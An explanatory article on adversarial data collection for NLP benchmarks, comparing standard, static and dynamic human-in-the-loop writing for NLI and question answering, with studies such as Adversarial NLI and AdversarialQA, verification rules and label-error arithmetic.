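# Dynamic and static adversarial data collection with human writers for NLP benchmarks

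## Background: three ways to have people write a dataset

Adversarial data collection is a method for building datasets that researchers in natural language processing (NLP) use to train and test models. With a model running alongside, a person tries to write examples for a language task that the model gets wrong but other people get right. The model can stay the same throughout, or researchers can retrain it on the new examples and have people write against the improved version. In the older procedure, people write examples from instructions for a fee, with no model involved. Which procedure yields the best training data seems to depend a good deal on how long the writing goes on.

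### Two tasks and how models learn them

Most of the research concerns two tasks. In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives a text (the premise) and a sentence (the hypothesis) and must decide how they relate. Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is definitely true (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true (neutral), and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is definitely false (contradiction). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) used these examples in its instructions to about 2,500 online workers. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote one new caption per label. The resulting Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) has 570,152 sentence pairs. Some later studies merge neutral and contradiction into a single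 label, "not entailed".

Extractive question answering pairs a passage with a question whose answer is a stretch of words in the passage. If the passage says that precipitation falls under gravity, and the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?", the model should pick out "gravity". Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected 107,785 such questions on 536 Wikipedia articles for *SQuAD*. They gave workers about four minutes per paragraph and disabled copying and pasting, so that people would phrase questions in their own words.

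The studies of 2018 to 2022 mostly used BERT and RoBERTa, neural networks already trained on large amounts of ordinary text. Newer models have since replaced both. To turn such a network into an NLI classifier, researchers add a small output layer that produces one score per label, then continue training the network on labelled examples, a stage called fine-tuning. They use the training set to adjust the network's weights and the validation set (or development set) to choose settings and decide when to stop, and they leave the test set untouched until the end. SNLI has 550,152 training pairs and 10,000 each for development and testing, and each original caption occurs in only one of the three parts. Rajpurkar and colleagues likewise divided SQuAD by article, with 80% for training and 10% each for development and testing.

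This precaution keeps the test captions out of the training data. The three parts still overlap in another way, because the same pool of workers wrote all of them from the same instructions.

### What goes wrong when people write freely

Workers who have to write many false captions for photos soon settle on formulas, such as adding "not" or saying that somebody is sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) measured how well these formulas reveal the label. The study trained fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as a bag of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, the classifier should do no better than always choosing the most common label, which scores 34.3% on the SNLI test set, but it scored 67.0%. On MultiNLI, a later corpus with more varied genres,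 it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, against a baseline of about 35%.

Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artifacts: accidental regularities in the written examples that reveal the label without the intended reasoning. To find the words responsible, they computed the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label,

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) · p(label) ) ],

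which is positive when word and label occur together more often than chance would have it. "Nobody", "no" and "sleeping" pointed to contradiction, as did "cat", presumably because so many of the photos show dogs. Modifiers such as "tall" and "sad" pointed to neutral, and generic nouns such as "animal" and "instrument" to entailment. Length was informative too. The median neutral hypothesis had nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. Part of the blame probably lies with the instructions, whose sample answers contain "animals", "outdoors" and a clause of purpose ("to catch a stick"), all of which turned up again as artifacts. Even the most telling words are fairly rare, though, so there is no short list of offenders to delete.

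These patterns inflate the score without making any single example wrong. A model that has learned to associate "nobody" with contradiction gains from it on the test set as well. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test set into the examples that fastText got right without the premise ("easy") and the rest ("hard"), and ran three strong NLI models of the time on both. The best of them scored 86.5% on the full SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. The hard score may slightly underestimate real ability, since that part over-represents sentences whose surface cues point to the wrong label, but the full-set score clearly overstated it. An out-of-distribution test, whose examples come from a different source than the training data, is one way to catch the problem, since its writers may not share the same habits.

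These habits have persisted. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as a hypothesis-only model's top cues for contradiction. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports artifacts in hypotheses written by language models too. Classifiers trained on those hypotheses did much better on other machine-written sets than on SNLI, which suggests that different language models produce similar artifacts. Makers of new datasets still run the hypothesis-only test, as in *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures.

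### Three procedures

If writers rely on recipes, one remedy is to show them when a recipe no longer works. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) compared two versions of this remedy with the ordinary procedure over 20 rounds.

- **Standard collection.** Writers compose examples without seeing any model.
- **Static adversarial collection.** Writers try to fool a model that never changes.
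- **Dynamic adversarial collection** (often DADC). Writers try to fool a model that researchers retrain on the collected data after each round.

The target model is the model that the writers try to fool. A round is one cycle of writing and checking, followed by retraining in dynamic collection. Verifiers are people other than the writer who check each example by labeling it independently. The fooling rate is the share of written examples that the target model gets wrong and people get right.

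| | Standard | Static adversarial | Dynamic adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the writer sees | Text and instructions | Text, instructions and the target's prediction for each attempt | Text, instructions and the target's prediction for each attempt |
| What the writer is after | A valid example | A valid example that the original target gets wrong | A valid example that the latest target gets wrong |
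| What changes between rounds | Nothing | Nothing | The target, after training on the examples so far |

The target model is needed only during collection. Afterwards, anyone can train any model on the dataset, though examples written against one model may not be useful to another. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) also observes that standard collection is a limiting case of adversarial collection, in which the target model is always wrong and so every question passes.

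### One premise, two rounds

One of the premises that Wallace and colleagues used is a paragraph about the physicist Michael Faraday. He was born in September 1791, the third of four children. His father James, a blacksmith and the third of ten children, had married Margaret Hastwell in 1786, and the family later took rooms over a coach-house in London. Workers had to write statements that were either true or not definitely true given the paragraph. The following hypothetical sequence uses three of their actual sentences to show how the procedures differ.

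Under standard collection, the first-round writer sees the paragraph and the request, then types "michael faraday's mother was named margaret" (a real submission). In round two, another writer sees the same screen, with no sign that somebody has already used the mother's name. Because the fact is easy to find, the dataset may well end up with a second sentence about it.

Under static adversarial collection, the writer tries the same sentence, but the target labels it correctly, so there is no bonus. The writer next tries "The home of the Faradays, in London, was very crowded," which takes more inference, but the target gets this right too, as it did in the experiment. Then the writer notices that James had nine siblings and submits "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts." If the target mislabels this sentence and the verifiers confirm the writer's label, the writer earns a bonus.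 The target in round two is the same model with the same weakness, so anyone who rediscovers the trick can earn another bonus with "James Faraday had nine brothers and sisters."

Dynamic adversarial collection starts from the same model, so its first round looks no different to the writer. Researchers then fine-tune the target on all the verified examples, including the one about uncles and aunts. In the second round, the target may correctly handle a sentence that requires counting siblings, so the writer has to try something else, perhaps the dates: "Michael's parents had been married for at least four years when he was born." If that sentence fools the target, researchers add it to the training data too. A few sentences about siblings may not teach a model to count them, however. The sentence about uncles and aunts actually came from the twentieth round, where it fooled a target that had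 already been updated nineteen times.

The hope is that a long series of target models will lead writers to cover most of the reasoning that the task requires, but writers may instead settle on odd sentences of a few kinds that models happen to get wrong. The design of the procedure does not determine which will happen.

### Neighbouring methods

Three other techniques also use a model's mistakes or doubts to improve data, and the literature sometimes files them under the same heading.

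Adversarial filtering works on examples that already exist. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, introduced it for a multiple-choice task about what happens next in a video. A language model generated 1,023 candidate wrong endings for each caption, and the algorithm repeatedly swapped endings that a set of classifiers found easy for ones that they found hard. The classifiers looked only at style, and their accuracy sank from about 60% to near chance. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied a related algorithm, AFLite, to whole datasets. It goes as follows:

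1. Split the data at random many times, and each time train a simple classifier on one part and run it on the other.
2. Give each example a predictability score, the number of correct predictions of its label divided by the number of all predictions made for it while it was held out.
3. Discard the examples with the highest scores, provided they exceed a threshold, and start again with what remains.

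Filtering SNLI in this way cut model accuracy from 92% to 62%. Training on the filtered data raised accuracy on parts of HANS, an out-of-distribution test of syntactic shortcuts, in one case from 28.2% to 46.3%, but lowered it slightly on some other tests. A filter can only keep what people have already written, and it has side effects that Gururangan and colleagues foresaw. If it removes every contradiction containing "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels. Removing easy examples can also remove real knowledge, such as the fact that a dog is an animal. In adversarial collection, by contrast, the writer learns immediately whether the model answered correctly and can write a different example if it did.

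In an automatic attack, a program rather than a writer alters an existing example, by introducing typos, swapping words or adding a distracting sentence, until the model fails. A small change to a sentence can change its meaning, and with it the correct label, so programs tend to make only safe edits, which limits the variety of failures they find. Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Trick Me If You Can*, tried an automatic paraphraser on paragraph-length quiz questions and got a valid paraphrase 3% of the time.

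Active learning is the method most similar to adversarial collection. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Strubell and Hovy, 2022) defines it as letting the model choose which data people should label, with the aim of high accuracy from few labels. A common rule is to pick the inputs the model is least certain about. Active learning needs an existing pool of unlabelled texts, whereas in adversarial collection people write the texts themselves. They can therefore look for errors the model makes confidently, which an uncertainty rule would miss.

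### Origins

The immediate predecessor was a contest described in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which was adapted from a competition in computer security. "Builders" submitted language systems, and "breakers" wrote pairs of nearly identical sentences, hoping that a system would get one right and the other wrong. For instance, a breaker might change "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!" to fool a system that treats "mad" as negative. Breakers could study the systems' outputs on a development set but could not test their sentences on a live model.

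The same year, *Mastering the Dungeon* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) combined live feedback and retraining in Mechanical Turker Descent, a game in which groups of 30 workers taught a virtual dragon to follow typed commands. Over five rounds, workers learned after each example whether the previous round's model already got it right. The bonus went to those whose examples trained the best dragon, so the procedure was dynamic but not quite adversarial. (The paper uses "static" for ordinary collection without a model, which could be confused with collection against a fixed model.) For the same total pay, the game's data gave 41.8% accuracy and ordinary data 33.4%. Model feedback accounts for only a small part of that difference. In versions with a fixed number of examples per worker, adding it raised accuracy from 38.6% to 40.2%.

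People were soon writing examples to defeat a live model. For *Trick Me If You Can*, trivia enthusiasts wrote 1,213 quiz questions in an interface that updated the machine's guesses as they typed. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, added systematic retraining, with three rounds of offensive messages written to get past a detector. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, also retrained the target model, but for inference, and Bartolo and colleagues had people write questions to fool three fixed models of increasing strength. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, opened a public web platform for this kind of writing with four tasks, namely inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection.

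## Inside one round: how a writer is set against a model

Each round consists of hundreds or thousands of short contests between a writer and the target model. Nie and colleagues set rules for these contests that several later projects adapted. One contest in their second round went like this:

1. The writer sees a passage and a label. The passage explains that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The label is contradiction, which the interface words as "definitely incorrect".
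2. The writer types a hypothesis to fit the label: "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat."
3. The target returns a probability for each of the three labels. Here it wrongly favours entailment.
4. Had the target chosen contradiction, the writer would have tried again with the same passage and label, up to ten times (five in the first round). Since it did not, the writer stops and explains what the right answer is or what may have misled the model.
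5. Two verifiers label the pair. One chooses contradiction and the other neutral, so a third breaks the tie, in favour of contradiction.
6. The writer receives a bonus on top of the standard rate, because the target was wrong and the verifiers confirmed the label.
7. The example goes into the dataset. If the verifiers had agreed on a different label, theirs would have replaced the writer's, and if nobody had agreed with anybody, Nie and colleagues would have thrown the example away.

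In the first round, the median verified example took two tries and about two minutes. In the second, against a stronger model, it took four tries and a little over three minutes. Almost every step could have been designed differently, and these choices affect what ends up in the dataset.

### Feedback, attempts and labels

At minimum, the writer learns whether the target was right. Probabilities also show which wordings bring it closer to an error. If the target gives the correct label 98% for one wording and 60% for another, the second is probably worth pursuing. On Dynabench, Kiela and colleagues also offer an "inspect model" view, which estimates how much each word contributed to the prediction. This extra feedback should help writers find errors faster, but it may also tie the examples more closely to one model's quirks. From the second round on, Nie and colleagues guarded against this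 by training several versions of the target with different random seeds and picking one at random for each turn. None of these studies compared showing probabilities with showing only whether the target was right, so it is hard to say how much the choice matters.

Writers who make several attempts at the same text can form a theory of what the model cannot do. Wallace and colleagues asked writers for ten hypotheses per premise, showed them the model's prediction after each one, and found that this led to harder examples. Their writers kept going after fooling the model, whereas those in Nie and colleagues' study stopped at the first success.

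The drawback is that a writer who finds a weakness in the model can keep using it. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) trained about twenty people to write messages that a hate speech detector would misclassify. Some writers began using templates, repeating the same sentence with a different group each time, partly to cover many groups and partly to raise their success rate. These entries were easy for a model to learn, and Vidgen and colleagues banned the practice.

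Another way to get variety is to change the starting point. Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *DynaSent*, had some writers edit a sentence from a real review until it fooled a sentiment model, while others started from nothing. The edited sentences were more like natural ones in length and vocabulary. (Later tools go further and suggest whole examples.)

Either the project or the writer can choose the label. If the project assigns it, writers cannot spend all their time on whichever label the target handles worst. Letting writers choose frees them to write whatever occurs to them, but the mix of labels may become unbalanced. In Vidgen and colleagues' first round, writers labelled their own entries, and 65% were hateful. Wallace and colleagues also let writers choose but asked for balance during training, and 55% to 59% of the examples were non-entailed.

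Assigning writers a label to aim for does not guarantee balanced data either. In the training data of Nie and colleagues, 42% of the examples are neutral and only 26% are contradictions. This may be because the training set also includes failed attempts, and writers would have made more of these for labels on which the model was hard to fool.

### When the target counts as wrong

In a classification task, the target model is wrong if its label differs from the writer's, so what counts as an error depends on the number of labels. Labeling a neutral sentence as a contradiction is an error under the three-label scheme of Nie and colleagues, but not under the scheme of Wallace and colleagues, who merged those two labels because people often disagree about the boundary between them.

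Question answering needs a rule for answers that are nearly the same. Bartolo and colleagues compared the target's answer with the writer's by word overlap. Precision is the share of the target's words that also occur in the writer's answer, recall is the share of the writer's words that also occur in the target's, and

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

The target wins if F1 is above 40%. Suppose the writer highlights "New York" and the target answers "New York City". Two of the target's three words match, so precision is 2/3. Both of the writer's words match, so recall is 1. F1 is then (2 · 2/3 · 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 80%, and the target wins. Bartolo and colleagues set the threshold fairly low to allow for such cases, where more than one stretch of text would be an acceptable answer.

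A rule of this kind can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, as the paragraph about Michael Faraday illustrates. If the question is who married Margaret Hastwell, the answer is "James Faraday". A target that answers "Michael Faraday" has named the son instead of the father, but one of the two words matches, so F1 is 50% and the target wins. If the question is where Michael was born and the writer highlights "Newington", a target that answers "Newington, Surrey, on September 22, 1791" has found the right place, but the extra words reduce precision to 1/6. Recall is 1, F1 is 29%, and the writer wins. Verifiers would not catch this second error because they check the writer's answer, not the target's.

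No such simple rule exists for tasks in which a model produces free text. Kiela and colleagues suggest turning these tasks into multiple choice or asking the writer whether the output is good enough. The second option leaves the decision to the writer, who has an interest in the model failing.

### Bonuses and wrong labels

When a writer submits an example, nobody has yet verified the writer's label. The system can only compare it with the model's prediction, and the two also differ when the model is right and the writer is wrong. A bonus paid immediately for a mismatch therefore rewards the writer's mistakes as well as the model's.

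Nie and colleagues and Wallace and colleagues avoided this by paying the bonus only after other people had confirmed the label. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) based the bonus only on the target's errors. Writers earned $0.75 for five questions and another $0.15 for each one the target got wrong. Other workers then checked about 20% of the questions, and the researchers discarded all of a writer's work if at least a fifth of their checked questions were faulty.

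Bartolo and colleagues also relied on spot checks for their training data. They paid $2.00 per task, in which a writer composed up to five questions that beat the target. They reviewed 5 · log₁₀(n) + 1 of a writer's n tasks, rounded down, or 11 tasks out of 100 and 16 out of 1,000. They removed 99 workers whose success rate fell below 80%, along with everything those workers had written. Such checks catch careless writers but miss most of the occasional mistakes that careful writers make.

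### How selection concentrates label errors

Those occasional mistakes matter more than one might expect. Take a task with two labels. Say the writer gives the wrong label with probability n, the target predicts the wrong label with probability e, and the two kinds of error are independent. There are four possibilities:

- Writer and target are both right, with probability (1 − n)(1 − e). They agree.
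- The writer is right and the target wrong, with probability e(1 − n). They disagree, and the model error is genuine.
- The writer is wrong and the target right, with probability n(1 − e). They disagree, and the example is mislabelled.
- Both are wrong, with probability ne. As there is only one wrong label to choose, they agree.

An apparent model error is simply a disagreement. The mislabelled share of apparent errors is therefore

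n(1 − e) / [n(1 − e) + e(1 − n)].

With writers who mislabel 5% of their examples, 10,000 attempts turn out as follows:

| Target's error rate e | Genuine model errors | Mislabelled examples | Mislabelled share of apparent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,850 | 350 | 11% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 32% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 84% |

The writers are equally careful in every row. As the target improves, genuine errors become rare and mislabelled examples become slightly more common, because a better target disagrees with more of the wrong labels. When the target and the writer have the same error rate, half of the apparent errors are false, whatever that rate is. Writers also gain more from deliberately mislabelling examples as the target improves. Against a target with a 5% error rate, a correct label produces a disagreement 5% of the time and a deliberately wrong one 95%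 of the time. This is the best argument for withholding the bonus until somebody has checked the label.

The independence assumption is strong, because a convoluted sentence may confuse both the writer and the target. They are then both wrong more often than the product ne implies, and genuine errors and mislabelled examples become rarer by the same amount. This lowers the mislabelled share if the target errs more often than the writer, and raises it if the target errs less often. Tasks with three labels complicate this further, because the writer and target can disagree and both be wrong.

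Verification removes most of the mislabelled examples if the verifiers' mistakes are also independent. In the 5% row, one verifier with a 5% error rate would pass about 24 of the 475 mislabelled examples and 451 of the genuine model errors, returning the mislabelled share to 5%. If two such verifiers both had to agree with the writer, the share would drop to about 0.3%. These estimates are surely optimistic, because a sentence that misled the writer is likely to mislead some of the verifiers as well.

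### What verifiers reject in practice

The figures from *Adversarial NLI* follow the same pattern. In the first round, the target model's label differed from the writer's on 29.68% of the examples, and verifiers confirmed a model error on 18.33%. In the second round, the rates were 16.59% and 8.07%. Verifiers failed to confirm 38% of the apparent errors in the first round and 51% in the second. This share rose because confirmed errors fell faster than unconfirmed ones, not because the writers became sloppier. Unconfirmed errors fell from 11.4% to 8.5% of all examples. The third round, which used more varied passages, had rates similar to the second, at 17.47% and 8.60%.

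Not every rejected example is mislabelled, though, because many sentences have no single right label and people reject those too. If every rejected example were mislabelled, the formula would imply that writers mislabelled about 14% of their examples in the first round and 9% in the second (these figures are approximate because the task has three labels). Some writers probably did mislabel that often. On SNLI and MultiNLI, which people wrote without a model in the loop, individual validators disagreed with the writer's label about 14% to 15% of the time.

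Wallace and colleagues kept an example only if the first three verifiers agreed on its label or, failing that, if four out of five agreed after two more were added. This rule removed 30% of the examples from standard collection, 35% of those written against the fixed target and 37% of those written against the changing one. Most of the rejections would apparently have happened without any adversary. However, these figures cover all examples, not just the apparent model errors, where the formula predicts the concentration.

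Bartolo and colleagues used a much more lenient test: a question passed if at least one of three other people gave a matching answer. The pass rate was 88% for questions written against the weakest of their three targets, 85% for the middle one and 83% for the strongest. The formula predicts such a decline, but they point out that stronger targets also lead writers to ask more complex questions, which people may fail to answer even when the questions are sound.

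Agreement among verifiers does not prove that a label is right. In one example from *Adversarial NLI*, Greg gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing in a survey, and the hypothesis is "He gave some of the information he felt comfortable sharing." The writer and verifiers called this a contradiction because people who say "some" usually mean "not all". The target model predicted entailment, which is defensible in formal logic, but the dataset records it as a model error.

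Another hypothesis gives the ages of a 1978 film and its 2004 remake as 41 and 15 years. Both verifiers accepted this as entailed, which was correct in 2019. An expert who examined 500 verified examples from each round flagged 3% to 4% of them as ambiguous or debatable.

Dataset builders usually discard disputed examples, which removes the evidence of where people disagree. Potts and colleagues collected five labels for every sentence and published all five. A label becomes official only if at least three people chose it. For "The price was okay, not too pricey", a line from a customer review, three people chose positive, one neutral and one mixed. Anyone who trains a model on the data can use that spread instead of treating the answer as obvious.

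### Which examples to keep

A project can keep only the examples that fooled the target, or every example that verifiers confirm. The first policy avoids spending training data on what the target could already handle, but it also discards the easy sentences, and with them part of the ordinary range of the task. The formula applies in full only to this policy. If a project keeps everything, the mislabelled share stays at the writers' own 5%, even before verification.

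The evidence on which policy trains better models is mixed. Nie and colleagues trained models on either verified model errors or an equal amount of unverified examples, and found the verified errors much more valuable. On the later rounds, models trained only on the unverified examples did no better than chance. But the two sets differed both in whether the target had failed and in whether anyone had checked the labels, so either difference could explain the result. The evaluation sets also consisted entirely of verified model errors, which favours training data of the same kind. For question answering, Kaushik and colleagues found that a random selection of adversarially written questions usually made better training data than only those that had fooled the target.

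In practice, projects have made quite different choices, often with one rule for training data and another for test data:

| | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Verified model errors, examples whose label the verifiers corrected, and unverified examples that the target got right | Verified model errors only |
| Bartolo and colleagues | Model errors, with spot checks on each writer | Model errors that at least one of three other people could answer |
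| Wallace and colleagues | All verified examples | A separate set that experts wrote without a model |
| Vidgen and colleagues | 80% of the entries, whether or not they fooled the target | 10% of the entries, about half of them by writers who are absent from the training data |

The difference is reasonable because wrong labels do less harm in training data than in a test set. Each label is one of thousands in the training data and has little influence, so a model can often learn the right pattern even if some are wrong. In a test set, every wrong label counts against a model that answers correctly. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%, and nobody can tell its apparent errors from real ones. Test sets are also small enough to check thoroughly, while checking a large training set is expensive. Kiela and colleagues put the average cost of writing and validating an example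 at about $1.00 for *Adversarial NLI*, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI.

Nie and colleagues avoided much of this work by adding every example on which the target's prediction matched the writer's label to the training data unchecked. These were about 70% of the first round's examples and 83% of the second's, and they make up roughly four fifths of the first round's training set and almost nine tenths of the second's. Their labels are likely to be right because the writer and the target both chose them. Under the same assumptions as before, with n = 5% and e = 30%, only about 2% of these examples are mislabelled, a smaller share than among all the writer's examples, because most of the wrong labels fall among the apparent errors.

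A test set also needs some writers who contributed nothing to the training data, or else shared habits inflate the score, as they did on SNLI. In Vidgen and colleagues' second round, the model did well when the same people had written the training and test entries, but substantially worse once some writers were held back from training. Nie and colleagues reserved certain writers for the test set from the start. They describe the difference in scores as negligible, but the RoBERTa model trained on all their data scored 53.7% on the full test set and 49.7% on the part by the reserved writers.

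## One fixed target: what it does to questions and to trained models

In static adversarial collection, the target model never changes, which makes it easier to tell what the target contributes. Most of the evidence comes from two studies of question answering. Bartolo and colleagues had people write questions against three fixed models of increasing strength, to compare weak targets with strong ones. Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned people to write with or without a target, to measure the effect of having one. The two studies seem to disagree about whether training on adversarial questions prepares a model for ordinary ones, but there is less conflict between their numbers than between their summaries.

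### Three targets, three datasets

The three targets of Bartolo and colleagues were BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. BiDAF is a question-answering network from 2017, an older design without the extensive pretraining of the other two. The researchers trained all three on SQuAD and then left them alone. On held-out SQuAD questions, BiDAF gave exactly the reference answer 65.5% of the time, BERT 82.7% and RoBERTa 86.9%. (This measure, called exact match, is stricter than F1.)

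Writers asked questions about passages from SQuAD, and only questions that the target failed to answer correctly entered the dataset. Of the 1,386 people who completed the training task, 752 qualified as writers. They produced 12,000 questions against each target: 10,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The project cost about $27,000, or 75 cents per question, including checks and the writers' training. The three datasets are usually called AdversarialQA, and later became the first round of the question-answering task on Dynabench. Below, "the BiDAF set" means the questions written against BiDAF, and likewise for the other two.

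| Target | Exact match on SQuAD | Attempts that beat the target | Average time per task | Human F1 on the resulting test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 65.5% | 59.4% | 9.2 minutes | 78.5 |
| BERT | 82.7% | 47.1% | 12.0 minutes | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 86.9% | 44.0% | 11.4 minutes | 73.7 |

Stronger target models were harder to beat, but by less than their accuracy on ordinary SQuAD questions would suggest. BERT makes half as many errors as BiDAF on SQuAD, yet writers succeeded against it only about a fifth less often. Writers beat RoBERTa, which misses about 13% of SQuAD questions, on 44% of their attempts.

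These success rates also count faulty questions. Multiplying each rate by the share of questions that later proved answerable gives approximate fooling rates of 52% for BiDAF (88% answerable), 40% for BERT (85%) and 36% for RoBERTa (83%).

The writers earned $2.00 per task, however difficult it was. Based on average times, that is about $13 an hour against BiDAF and $10 an hour against BERT or RoBERTa. People who work longer for the same money may become less careful, which could account for part of the decline in answerability.

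### Harder for people too

To measure how hard the questions were for people, Bartolo and colleagues picked one validator at random for each question and compared that person's answer with the writer's. Human F1 fell from 78.5 on the BiDAF set to 73.7 on the RoBERTa set. They describe this as a clear trend, but the exact-match scores on the test sets rise and then fall, from 62.6% for the BiDAF set to 63.9% for the BERT set and 58.7% for the RoBERTa set.

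Models can score higher than these human scores, which come from people with no special expertise and count an answer only if it matches the single one the writer highlighted. The researchers had also already removed every question that none of the validators could answer, which raised the scores. A model that scores 80 on the BiDAF set has therefore scored higher than a typical online worker, but that doesn't show that it understands the passages perfectly.

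The direction of the change still matters for anyone planning to use a strong target, because some of what makes a question hard for RoBERTa also makes it hard for people. As the target improves, writers find fewer questions that people can answer but the model can't.

### What the writers asked

To find out how the questions had changed, Bartolo and colleagues labelled 100 from each dataset with up to three of 13 types of reasoning. For 57% of the SQuAD questions, the passage states the answer in almost the same words as the question. An example is "Who was an important early figure in the Islamic revival in India?", where the passage calls somebody an important early twentieth-century figure in the Islamic revival in India. Only 8% of the questions in the BiDAF set matched the passage this closely.

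The adversarial questions relied more on paraphrase, outside knowledge and multi-step inference. One passage describes Tamara de Lempicka as the painter who represented the Art Deco style better than anyone else, and mentions that she married a lawyer named Tadeusz Lempicki. To answer "Into what family did the artist who represented the Art Deco style marry?", the reader has to identify the artist and then look for her marriage. Another passage mentions a severe drought in the Amazon in 2010 and an earlier one in 2005, and the question is "What occurred in 2005 and then again five years later?" Questions that needed several steps or outside knowledge became more common as the target got stronger.

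Writers also asked fewer "when" and "how" questions than SQuAD's writers did, and more "which", "where" and "why" questions. Their answers were less often dates, names or numbers, probably because models are good at guessing what kind of answer a question calls for. If a passage contains only one date, a model can answer a "when" question by picking that date. The longest run of words that a question shared with its passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD, 2.2 in the BiDAF set and 2.0 in the RoBERTa set. The questions were not longer than SQuAD's.

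The target may not explain all of this. Writers also read on the screen that the AI was quite smart, that they should avoid words from the paragraph and that they would need to ask hard questions. The original SQuAD writers worked several years earlier, under different instructions and with no model to beat. Most of the drop in shared words occurs between SQuAD and the BiDAF set, where the instructions, the writers and the presence of a target all changed. The change between the BiDAF and RoBERTa sets, where the main difference is the target, is small.

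The best sign that the particular target affects the questions people write is the number of comparisons, such as "Who was elected earlier, Robert Watson or Bert Bolin?" These made up 11% of the sampled questions in the BiDAF set, 1% in the BERT set and 3% in the RoBERTa set. Each sample had only 100 questions, so the exact shares are uncertain. An obvious explanation for the difference is that BiDAF is especially bad at comparisons, and people rewarded for its errors would soon notice.

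Results on DROP, a dataset in which 60% of the sampled questions involve comparisons, support this reading. After training on 10,000 SQuAD questions, BiDAF scored 8.6 F1 on a part of DROP, BERT 28.9 and RoBERTa 39.4. BERT and RoBERTa also did better on DROP after training on the BiDAF set than after training on questions written to fool them. In looking for BiDAF's weakness, the writers had apparently produced training questions for a skill that DROP also tests.

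### The same target, trained again

A question may beat a target because it requires something this kind of model cannot do, or because of chance in one training run. Fine-tuning starts some weights at random values and presents the training examples in random order. To estimate how much this matters, Bartolo and colleagues retrained each target ten times on the same SQuAD data and tested the new copies on the questions that had beaten the original.

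The original targets score 0% exact match on their own test sets by construction, as a correct answer would have kept the question out. (Their F1 is 5 to 6, because an answer can share a few words with the right one and still count as wrong.) The new copies did noticeably better:

| Target | Exact match, original | Exact match, new copies | F1, original | F1, new copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 0.0% | 11.6% | 5.5 | 21.3 |
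| BERT | 0.0% | 18.9% | 5.3 | 29.4 |
| RoBERTa | 0.0% | 16.1% | 5.9 | 26.7 |

A retrained but otherwise identical BERT correctly answered nearly a fifth of the questions that the original got wrong. It still failed on most of them, so the writers had found more than the quirks of one copy. But a model that goes from 0% to 19% on the BERT set may have learned nothing new, so later improvements should be measured from the score of a retrained copy. Bartolo and colleagues suggest using several models together as the target, which would make it harder for a question to succeed by luck.

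### Training on one set and testing on another

The datasets would be of limited use if each could only repair the model that writers had attacked. Bartolo and colleagues therefore trained all three models on each of the three sets and tested them on every other. For comparison, they also trained on 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages, which removes the amount of data and the choice of passages as explanations. RoBERTa's F1 scores, averaged over ten runs, were as follows:

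| RoBERTa trained on 10,000 questions from | SQuAD | BiDAF set | BERT set | RoBERTa set | DROP (part) | NaturalQuestions (part) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| BiDAF set | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| BERT set | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| RoBERTa set | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

The most surprising result, in the column for the RoBERTa set, is that training on questions written to defeat BiDAF, a much weaker model, helped RoBERTa about as much as training on questions written to defeat RoBERTa itself. After training on SQuAD questions, RoBERTa scored 22.1 F1 on the questions that people had written to defeat it. Training on other questions aimed at RoBERTa raised this to 41.0, and training on questions aimed at BiDAF raised it to 39.9. The 1.1-point gap is smaller than the variation between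 training runs.

Old adversarial datasets therefore remain useful for training when a better model comes along, and a stronger target model is not automatically a better choice. Of the three adversarial sets, the BiDAF set gave RoBERTa its best score on every test except the one made up of questions aimed at RoBERTa. BERT did better even on the BERT set after training on the BiDAF set (48.8 F1) than after training on the BERT set itself (47.9), though this gap too is well within the variation between runs.

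BiDAF, by contrast, did worse after training on questions written against it. It scored 11.6 F1 on the BiDAF set, compared with 15.7 after training on SQuAD questions, and its score on SQuAD fell from 54.3 to 20.9. BERT and RoBERTa could learn the patterns in these questions from 10,000 examples, but BiDAF could not. Whether adversarial data works therefore depends on the model trained on it as well as the model people wrote it against. A project that retrains a weak target might see little improvement because of the model rather than the questions.

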